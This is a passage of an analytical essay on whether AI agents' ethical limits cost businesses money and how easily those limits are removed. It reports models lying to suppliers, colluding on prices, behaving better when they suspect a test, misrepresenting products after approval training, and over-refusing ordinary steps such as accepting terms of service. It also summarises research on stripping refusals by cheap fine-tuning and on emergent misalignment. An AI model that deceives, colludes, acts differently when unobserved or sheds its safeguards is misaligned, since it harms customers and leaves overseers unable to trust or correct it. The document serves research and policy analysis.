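- In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its rivals and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped.
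- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Anthropic's system card, the technical report it published with the model, also points to the model's weak resistance to agents that try to exploit it. Training against deception could have made the model too trusting, which would link this weakness to good behavior, but nobody seems to have tested that. Memory limits are a simpler explanation for part of the fall. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory more often and had to compress the contents. It did much better at a lower setting, although still worse than Opus 4.7. If an ethical constraint had caused that part of the fall, less reasoning wouldn't normally have helped.

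Honesty may have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage in negotiation. Opus 4.7, which invented competing quotes, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 5.5 also got a lower price by lying. It was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which was 26% less than Opus 5.5 had been paying.

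An honest buyer gives up that method but can still ask for less, refuse a bad offer or look for a cheaper wholesaler. According to Andon Labs, the best models in the simulation get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that these methods can be enough. Measuring how much a model loses by being honest, though, would require running the same model twice, once free to lie and once not, with everything else the same.

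### Models that suspect a test

Models in these tests often realize that the market isn't real, which can make them behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". If models cheat more because they think the customers aren't real, the tests overstate how much they would cheat in real trade.

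A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because collusion was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it usually held back for fear of consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for rejecting collusion. A model that holds back because it expects to be punished in the test may not hold back in a business where it thinks nobody is watching. In TechFeed's account, Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, says that people can tell a video game from real life, but that nobody has shown that AI models can tell tests from real work as reliably.

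Suspicion can reduce earnings too. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark and treated ordinary setbacks as part of a test. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and came twelfth. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. Even so, a low score reached this way is poor evidence of how much its ethical limits would reduce its earnings in a real shop.

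Tests with real money have so far provided even less evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. One of the businesses, which printed funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Over 77 hours, models did best by spending little. The rules also required every business to offer easy refunds, which removed one of the main ways models had cheated in the simulation.

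### Training a model to win customers

The vending tests compare models that differ in many ways. El and Zou compared models with their own earlier versions, which comes closer to isolating the effect of competition on honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news.

For the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches, writing out its reasoning before each one. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each commented on the pitches and chose one. In a method they call rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict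 the customers' comments, so that it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked.

Each trained model then competed with its original version on 1,024 products that had not appeared in training. Equally good models would each win 50% of these contests. Another model, GPT-4o, compared every pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentation. Human evaluators checked the accuracy of this method.

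| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

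The relative increases are large, but the absolute ones are small. The 57.1% rise means about five more misleading pitches per thousand, and it occurred in a model that gained almost no sales. With text feedback, Llama won about 59 more contests per thousand and produced only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Subtler exaggeration could explain more, because a phrase like "high-quality materials" may mislead customers without being false.

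The abstract makes the trade-off between gains and harms look neater than it was by combining figures from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from Llama with text feedback. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% gain. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 percentage points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%, so the harm remains when the election figures come from the same run.

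The paper's strongest evidence is its social media figures, which come from a single run. Qwen won 57.5% of contests after training with text feedback, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Llama also became more engaging on the same task, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. This was the only one of ten combinations of model and harm in which training didn't increase the harm.

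El and Zou also tested whether people, and not only simulated customers, preferred the trained model's work. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the skill carried over to human readers. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't discover a false claim, return the item or avoid the seller next time. The experiment therefore measures only the advantage before the first sale, which those later reactions might reverse.

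These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Training small models for approval usually made them somewhat less truthful, even when they were told to be truthful, but there is little evidence that the false statements increased sales. If that holds for larger models, a developer could filter out misleading pitches before training and keep most of the gain in sales.

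### Rules under a performance target

Business agents usually have targets, and a target can pressure an agent to break a rule even if nobody asks it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) presents 40 scenarios to study this, in which an agent works toward a measurable goal over many steps. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that only rewards the agent for achieving it, which helps separate obedience from misconduct the agent chooses itself.

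The 12 models tested broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable, had the highest rate. Models often recognized the same actions as unethical when they judged them separately, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the violations. These models are now old, but rates still vary widely. In tests by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%. These benchmarks measure how often models break rules under pressure but not how much they gain by it, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how much performance a model would lose by following the rules.

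Sometimes an AI system may need only a one-line instruction to obey a rule. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, where AI systems manage other AI systems, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. Instructions were not enough for El and Zou's models. One plausible reason is that their training kept rewarding whatever won, while a finished model is under no such pressure when it receives an instruction.

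### Honesty, refusals and missing knowledge

People often use the term "alignment tax" for three different kinds of loss. The first is giving up one way of doing a task, as an honest salesperson does by trying to make a sale without lying. The second is refusing a task that the model could do. The third is lacking the knowledge to do a task for anyone, even someone with a good reason to ask. We can learn little about one kind of loss from evidence about the others.

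Honesty in the vending tests seems to lose a model substantial money in single deals, but the loss is hard to detect over a year. There is less evidence about refusals, and their effect depends largely on what the model refuses. Fable 5 wouldn't commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and most real businesses would lose nothing from that refusal. GPT-6.2 Astra's caution in the real-money test was less obviously useful. Faisal reports that it refused to accept websites' terms of service, which is an ordinary step in opening accounts and selling things online. Such refusals protect nobody in particular and can stop a business from operating.

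Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually clear example of how much missing knowledge can lower a test score. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new model kept most of the improvement.

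How much the 9.5-point drop matters depends on the customer. A security company that attacks its clients' systems to find weaknesses gets a worse tool, and explaining its purpose won't help, as it might with a model that refuses. A customer who wants help with accounting probably loses nothing, unless the missing material also taught skills that are useful elsewhere. Moonshot made the change to reduce the model's hacking ability, but a model that scores 81% could still help many attackers, so the company may have given up some usefulness for only modest protection.

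The AI researcher Beren Millidge answers the idea of a tax by arguing that constraints often make a system worth buying. A company that lets an agent spend its money wants one that follows its policies, reports its mistakes and resists strangers who try to talk it into a bad deal. Somebody has to watch an agent without these limits, so it isn't a cheaper version of the same product. TechRepublic, for instance, advises companies to have people review an agent's larger price changes, refund denials and claims to suppliers. These reviews take paid time, and a model that a company can trust needs fewer of them.

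Vending-Bench doesn't count these savings. Its score is the bank balance, with no deduction for supervision or for lawsuits the owner might face over a cartel. Opus 5 identified one proposed price floor as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, yet it later proposed similar arrangements. A real company would be liable for those agreements, and might well prefer Opus 5.5, which earned about $1,950 less and stayed out of cartels.

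Millidge's argument works best for constraints that protect the buyer, and is weaker for those that protect someone else at the buyer's expense. For example, an insurer that wants callers to believe wrongly that their policies cover floods has no reason to want an honest agent, unless the callers can find out the truth or a court can make the insurer pay.

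## How easily can ethical limits be removed from an AI system?

If the owners of the honest insurer decided that their human salespeople should start lying about floods, announcing a new policy wouldn't be enough. The firm's honesty consists of what managers praise, how experienced staff train new hires, what the contracts reward and what employees are willing to do. The owners would have to persuade or replace these people.

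Baron, Hannan and Burton measured part of the harm such a change does to a firm in *Labor Pains* (2001), a study of young technology firms. When leaders changed their basic model for managing employees, more people left, especially the most senior, and the firm later performed worse. The study covers employment practices in general, not ethics, and it measures disruption more than speed. People can also change their conduct quickly when the change doesn't offend them. Transplant centers largely stopped gaming the liver list within a year of the new rule, but the rule only took away their reason for doing it, which is easier than getting people to start doing something they object to.

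A model's ethical limits are stored in the same file of numbers as its skills, and anyone who has that file can change it. Unlike a manager in a human organization, that person doesn't have to win an argument or deal with experienced staff who quietly teach the old ways to new hires.

### What removal costs

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data undid much of a model's safety training. Even ordinary, harmless data weakened it somewhat. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists this kind of accidental damage as a risk. An insurer that fine-tunes an agent on its own policy documents could therefore weaken a limit it meant to keep.

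Deliberately removing an AI system's ethical limits was cheap from the start. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews early experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Removal has not become much more expensive with more capable models. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model according to *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. One tester spent under $500 on computing and about ten hours removing the model's limits. Its refusals fell from 100% to 5%, and it kept its core capabilities, according to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news summary.

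The honest insurer was giving up $100,000 a year in sales. If removing its agent's refusal to lie cost $500, two days of those sales would cover it.

Removing a model's ethical limits would still have a drawback if it damaged the model's other abilities, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured both harm and ability. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings for each. They scored how fully and convincingly each altered model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models had at least one such version that scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance.

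These results are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging setting, so a careless attempt would be less effective. Without the cap on lost ability, some altered models looked even more harmful but may have been too damaged to give useful help. Removing an ethical limit cleanly therefore takes some skill or patience, but it need not make the model much weaker.

Removing safeguards may also expose more dangerous ability in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models from the Llama and Qwen families before and after removing their safeguards. They estimated each model's dangerous ability by multiplying its rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on related technical questions. The difference between the intact and altered models grew with model size, because refusals in a larger model block access to more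 knowledge.

These experiments all tested refusals of dangerous requests. A model's refusal to mislead customers also comes from training, so it is probably about as easy to remove, but the experiments didn't test that. The closest evidence comes from El and Zou, whose small models usually became slightly less truthful when training rewarded persuasive pitches, although nobody was trying to make them lie.

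### Altered models in circulation

Many people have already removed refusals from AI models and shared the modified versions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 such versions published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and another 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new versions a month, not counting compressed copies. After a tool automated the work, the rate rose to about 338.

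In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found many more such models on the same site. They identified 11,598 among more than 700,000, or about one in sixty. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each. The two teams used different methods to identify altered models. 10a Labs ran an AI classifier once, without having people check its accuracy, and counted web pages, several of which may hold the same model. The totals are therefore rough, but both teams found thousands of altered models and rapid growth.

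Removing a model's ethical limits is hard to reverse once copies of the altered model have spread. Hugging Face took down one account after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of the models the account had published remained available elsewhere. A firm can at least try to restore a code of ethics it regrets dropping, but a developer can't retrieve a model's weights after publishing them.

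These numbers are weaker evidence about competition than they seem, because many of the altered models are small. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop but far smaller than the best models. A small model without refusals can't compete with a leading commercial agent at most work. Some people do pay for models without limits, though. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones. The survey found 1,643 applications using altered models. 10a Labs classed a quarter of them as openly malicious, and the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

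### Habits and gaps

A limit may last longer when the model lacks the knowledge for a task than when it has learned to refuse. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge and can use it once the refusal behavior is removed. To add missing knowledge, someone has to find the material and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping knowledge out of a model lasts longer than training the model to behave a certain way. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could contribute to weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the training documents. A more selective version, which used a second AI model to check suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did badly on questions about related but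 fairly harmless topics, and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject back. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) from relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

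O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 training steps a large amount of computing. They expected good training material to be the main obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might therefore need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to teach a model what was filtered out of its training data, compared with a few hundred dollars to undo a trained habit. But when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the information, so an agent with a search tool may not need to have learned it.

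Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for conduct, which is the more important limitation for business ethics. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

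Lying is clearly a matter of conduct, since an agent that knows what a policy covers knows enough to misdescribe it. A developer also would not want an agent that has never encountered deception, because it would probably be easy to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 sent thousands of simulated dollars to fraudulent wholesalers even though it had presumably read a great deal about fraud. Developers can turn limits on weapons or hacking into gaps in a model's knowledge, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but honesty, fair refunds and staying out of cartels will have to remain habits.

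### Attempts to make limits permanent

Developers would rather remove a dangerous skill from a finished model than retrain the model from scratch. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several removal methods at the AI company Reflection, using harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. No method removed a skill durably while leaving related skills intact.

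In one test, researchers trained two copies of a model to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both refused all 159 test questions. But when the researchers listed possible answers and asked about each in turn, the models picked the right one about 91% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the small model that wrote the lists did just as well on its own over the full set of questions.

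Proud and Fram's experiments with the programming language Perl gave clearer results. Gentle changes to the model reduced its ability to write working Perl without harming its other skills, but it regained at least half of the lost ability after being given eight examples. Stronger changes tended to damage its ability to write other programming languages as well, or made it produce broken output. They concluded that developers can't rely on this kind of removal alone to show that an open-weight model is safe.

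Researchers have also tried to strengthen refusals by exposing models to tampering during safety training. TamperBench included five models with defenses of this general kind, and tampering overcame them all. Proud and Fram found that a model prepared for one type of tampering resisted that type well but failed almost immediately against another. Developers have often reported that their defenses withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. As of late 2026, a developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that anyone who wants to remove its refusals will succeed.

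### When one bad habit spreads

A competitor that trains a limit out of its model may also cause harmful behavior it didn't intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models also began giving harmful answers to questions about power and society that were unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later work reproduced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with other narrow subjects, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

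*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After the fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

If the insurer trains its agent to lie about floods, the agent might therefore start lying about other things too, even to the insurer. It might report sales that it never made or hide complaints. Employers run a similar risk when they teach human staff to cheat customers, but a person can often treat deceiving customers as part of the job and stay honest with the employer. Current models seem to be worse at limiting their dishonesty in this way. An unreliable agent needs more supervision, which would cost the insurer some of what it gained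 from lying.

Several things limit this natural penalty:

- The damage is patchy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the training partly predicted where it would appear. A careful company might find and avoid the worst of it.
- Some of it can be repaired. In the financial-advice experiment, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered raised its honesty score above the original level and cut the share of misaligned answers roughly in half.
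- Removing a refusal is not the same as teaching bad conduct. The altered models in TamperBench kept most of their general ability, although that test didn't check whether they remained honest with their owners.

Nobody appears to have measured how deliberately removing an AI system's ethical limits affects the money it makes. In the vending machine tests, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and still earned its owner more than most honest models did. But Andon Labs didn't train it to lie, so the result is only weak evidence about deliberate removal.

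### Who is able to remove a limit

The examples so far have mostly involved people who have a model's weights. Most businesses instead pay to use a closed model, which they can access only through its developer's service. This gives them fewer ways to change the model's behavior and gives the developer more ways to stop them.

| Route | What a deployer or rival can change | What the original developer can do about it |
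|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Refusals and other trained habits | Almost nothing once others have copies |
| Fine-tuning sold by the developer | Some trained habits, if the service accepts the training data | Screen the data, test the result, close the account |
| Instructions to a closed model | Conduct that the developer's training leaves open | Monitor use, update the model, close the account |
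| A new model trained on the old one's outputs | Whatever the new model's maker chooses to imitate or leave out | Restrict access to the outputs, but not alter the new model |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, points out. However, *MAIAM* notes that Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Some customers may also disguise harmful training data well enough to pass the developer's checks. But the altered model remains on the developer's computers, so the developer can still delete it.

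Giving the system plain instructions is the easiest method, and a dishonest deployer will probably try it first. An agent trained only for intent alignment has no ethical limit to remove, so the insurer can just tell it to lie. Models differ in how far they comply with such instructions. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found that it complied with harmful instructions from deployers more than the Western models in the comparison did.

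A rival can also get around a developer's control through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The rival collects a large number of good answers and trains its own model to imitate them. If it leaves out the refusals, it can copy much of the skill without copying the limits. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues that used the same selectivity for a good purpose, training small models on filtered outputs so that they would lack an unwanted ability. Closed weights don't prevent distillation, because customers have to see the model's answers to use it.

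A company can also build its own capable model without strong limits, rather than remove them from a competitor's. Kimi K2.5 had abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with dangerous uses, but refused far fewer requests about weapons.

Closed weights therefore make a model's ethical limits harder for deployers to remove, which restores some of the resistance to change found in a human organization. An insurer that rents a closed model is like a company that hires staff from an agency with its own code of conduct. The company can't rewrite the code, but it can switch agencies. The agency can still change its own code, just as the developer can retrain its model at any time, and customers may not notice.

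### A delay of about three months

The protection that closed weights offer depends on how good the best open model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A publicly available closed model had first reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

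The delay changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and no better open model had appeared by December 3, 29 days later. Three earlier releases that Raschka lists were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The delay is longer for cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

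When a developer releases a closed model with a new ability and a limit on its use, anyone who wants roughly the same general ability without the limit can expect to wait about three months for an open model that has it. Removing the open model's refusals may then take only days, so the developer has a head start but no lasting protection.

This estimate could be too short or too long for a particular business. Test scores may not capture everything that matters to a customer, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. The laboratories may also have had stronger private models for some time, which would make the true technical gap wider. A three-month-old model would probably be good enough for routine telephone sales, but if both insurers need the very best agent to win customers, the one that relies on an altered open model will always be a little behind.

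### Human findings that relied on slow change

Frank's argument that honest firms can solve commitment problems depends on honesty being hard to switch off. A customer trusts a salesperson with a good record partly because people rarely change character overnight. A deployer that controls an open-weight model can replace an honest agent with a dishonest one between two phone calls, and the voice may sound the same. The customer can therefore rely on the agent's past conduct only if there is some reason to think the same model is still answering.

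The same problem affects the evidence on corporate culture from Guiso and colleagues, because employees come to trust their managers by watching what they do over years. The studies of social responsibility and profit also depend on a firm behaving this year much as it did last year. A good record for one version of a model may give customers little evidence of how the next version, or a fine-tuned copy, will behave.

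In the experiments that Huber and colleagues organized, competition made people behave only slightly worse on average. But the organizers could change only participants' incentives, not their moral habits, whereas a company under competitive pressure can edit a model's habits directly. The small effect in people is therefore no reason to expect a small one in AI.

Other findings apply even when conduct can change quickly. Shleifer argued that owners give up ethical conduct when competition makes them poorer, and this applies whether they run AI agents or employ people. Because an AI system's ethical limits are cheap to remove, its conduct can change within days of the owner's decision, whereas retraining a workforce might take years. But humans still make that decision, and some of the owners, managers and engineers who control the model will keep a costly limit because they believe in it.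 The lesson of the transplant reform also applies, because the new rule worked by making a trick useless, whatever the hospitals' staff believed.

In one respect, a closed model may support a stronger promise of honesty than a human workforce can. A sales manager can always pressure employees who have rent to pay, and some will give in. If a developer has trained its model firmly against lying and keeps control of the weights, the insurer can't wear the agent down by threatening its job. The insurer's promise would then rest on a limit it can't remove without switching to another model.

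## What changes when a worker can be copied exactly?

An insurer that wants more people like its best salesperson, who never lies, can only hire people who seem similar and hope they learn from her. If its best seller is an AI agent, it can run a thousand identical agents as soon as it has the computing power. The findings about ethics in human organizations come from places where conduct passes slowly and imperfectly from one person to another, so many of them might not hold for AI agents.

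### How practices spread inside firms

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) examined why good practices in one part of a company so often fail to spread to the rest. Szulanski had often found one unit performing twice as well as a comparable unit of the same firm, and in extreme cases ten times as well. The study covered 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and costing methods, in eight companies, including Chevron and Kaiser Permanente. It used 271 questionnaires from the units that had the practice, the units that wanted it and third parties.

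Lack of knowledge hindered the transfer of practices between units more than poor motivation did, although managers tended to blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of other people's ideas. The biggest obstacle was that the receiving unit lacked the background to absorb the practice. The next two, roughly equal, were that nobody knew exactly why the practice worked and that the two units found it hard to communicate. The study found only correlations, included few of the transfers that failed completely, and didn't look at ethics. Still, selling without lying is partly a skill, and people who have it may not be able to explain it.

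Szulanski drew on the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who argued in 1982 that a firm preserves its know-how mainly by using it. No manual contains all of it, and each worker knows one part of the routine and recognizes the signals to start it. A firm that opens a second plant therefore has to move experienced people there or train newcomers beside them, which takes time and weakens the first plant. Nelson and Winter repeat the philosopher Michael Polanyi's story of a machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

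A copy of a model has the same parameters as the original, so it needs no further teaching, and nobody has to understand why the original works. A developer can copy a model's honesty without being able to explain what makes the model honest, but it will also copy any faults it hasn't noticed.

### Paying for a limit once

Suppose a firm teaches 100,000 salespeople to sell without lying, and the course and lost working time cost $400 a person, or $40 million in total. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, training their replacements costs another $8 million annually. The course won't work on everyone, and if it fails with one person in twenty, 5,000 salespeople will still lie.

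Suppose a developer spends $10 million training a model to follow the same limit and testing that it does. That comes to $10 a copy if a million copies work at once, $100 with 100,000 copies, and $10,000 with only 1,000, which is far more than the human course costs. The two methods cost the same per worker at 25,000 copies, so copying saves money mainly for developers with many customers.

Frequent new versions reduce the saving. A developer that releases two versions a year and repeats all the work each time spends $20 million a year, or $200 for each of 100,000 copies. After its first year, the human firm spends an average of $80 per employee. Developers can probably reuse much of their training material, but they must check that each new version has kept the limit.

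Copying also lowers only one part of the net handicap, the cost of compliance. Each copy that won't lie about floods still loses the sales a lie would have closed, so this loss grows with the number of copies. The honest insurer from the earlier example had a handicap of $40,000 a year after it replaced its staff with AI agents and lost the benefit of staff loyalty. Eliminating its $20,000 compliance cost would still leave a handicap of $20,000.

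Small firms may benefit most from sharing the cost of training an honest agent. Shleifer expected poorer firms to give up ethical conduct first, and these firms struggle to afford training. A broker who takes ten calls a day can rent the same honest agent as a national insurer and pay only for those calls, but the broker must still be able to survive the sales lost through honesty.

### Limits that outlast the founders

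A human firm's ethics can fade without anyone deciding to drop them. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of the people the founders trained will still be there after five years. Nelson and Winter described how routines change when someone with unique knowledge leaves. The successor pieces the job together from whatever clues remain, and colleagues give advice that serves their own interests. Firms try to prevent such changes by choosing, training and monitoring their staff, but don't always succeed.

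Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how copying could keep workers' values from drifting. The workers are whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the behavior of particular human brains. An organization could save the state of one emulation, test its loyalty by putting copies through staged situations, and then fill a bureaucracy, an army or a police force with copies of the version it trusted. The organization would replace each worker after a short period with a fresh copy of the same saved state, before experience could change the worker's values.

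Deployers can already do something similar with today's AI agents, although these are not brain emulations, by starting each task with a new session of the same model. Earlier sessions don't affect the new one unless someone has kept notes or retrained the model. An agent that handles angry customers all day can therefore be as patient on the last call as on the first.

Shulman thought that uniform, unchanging officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

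Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, extended the argument to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Computers can store data with almost no errors by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ, so a detailed record of an institution's values need never decay. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create an institution with such a record and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue those values for millions of years. They leave open whether anyone will do this.

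A perfect record of values doesn't guarantee that the systems acting on it will stay faithful to it, because they have to learn about a changing world, and learning may change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could reset its systems often, have fresh copies supervise more experienced ones, and put a hard decision to several copies that have each received the evidence in a different order. They are less certain about this part of the argument than about the part on storage.

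In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) doubted that the benefits of such uniformity would outweigh its drawbacks. He pointed out that a mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Copies that adapt to different jobs may therefore develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. An organization that keeps resetting its workers to one template also loses what they have learned, and the best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson accepted, however, that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to share values.

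Hanson's objection applies to ordinary businesses too. An insurance agent that starts afresh on every call can't remember which explanations of flood cover confused people last week. The insurer can keep notes for it, but notes can also carry bad habits from one call to the next.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that a dominant institution could keep others from using unaligned AI, so its own systems would not need to be competitive. Companies do have to compete, so a developer that can preserve an honest model perfectly may still have to replace it within months because rivals have better ones. The successor may behave worse, as Claude Opus 5 did after the more honest Opus 4.8 in the vending machine tests. Copying keeps a limit from being lost through forgetting or staff turnover, but an owner can still choose to replace the model or, if they control the weights, remove the limit by fine-tuning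 whenever honesty becomes inconvenient.

### The same flaw in every copy

Misconduct in human firms is usually scattered among individual workers. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) studied American financial advisers whose firms merged between 1999 and 2011, using substantiated customer complaints to identify fraud. In the three years after a merger, 1.80% of the advisers committed fraud. The rate was 15.19% among those who had also committed fraud in the three years before the merger, and 1.65% among the rest.

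A firm can therefore reduce its risk by watching or dismissing known offenders. But these figures also imply that about nine in ten of the later offenders had clean records for the earlier period, because far more people had no record than had one. A manager of human staff has to look for a small number of offenders, most of whom have given no recent warning.

Copies of one model share the same tendencies, even though their answers vary from one session to the next, so they don't divide into a few offenders and an honest majority. If an insurer's model wrongly treats basements as included in flood cover, every copy will tend to give that wrong answer when a caller asks about a basement. If 1.8% of callers ask, the insurer will mislead about as many people as a firm in which 1.8% of the salespeople lie on every call.

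The consequences differ even though the totals match. The human firm faces a variety of complaints spread over several years. The firm with AI agents may hear nothing until a storm floods thousands of basements, and then face all the claims together. A company may be able to afford refunds spread over several years but go bankrupt if the same amount came due in one week. A trick that persuades one copy to break a rule will probably work on the others, so a dishonest customer who discovers it can use it repeatedly.

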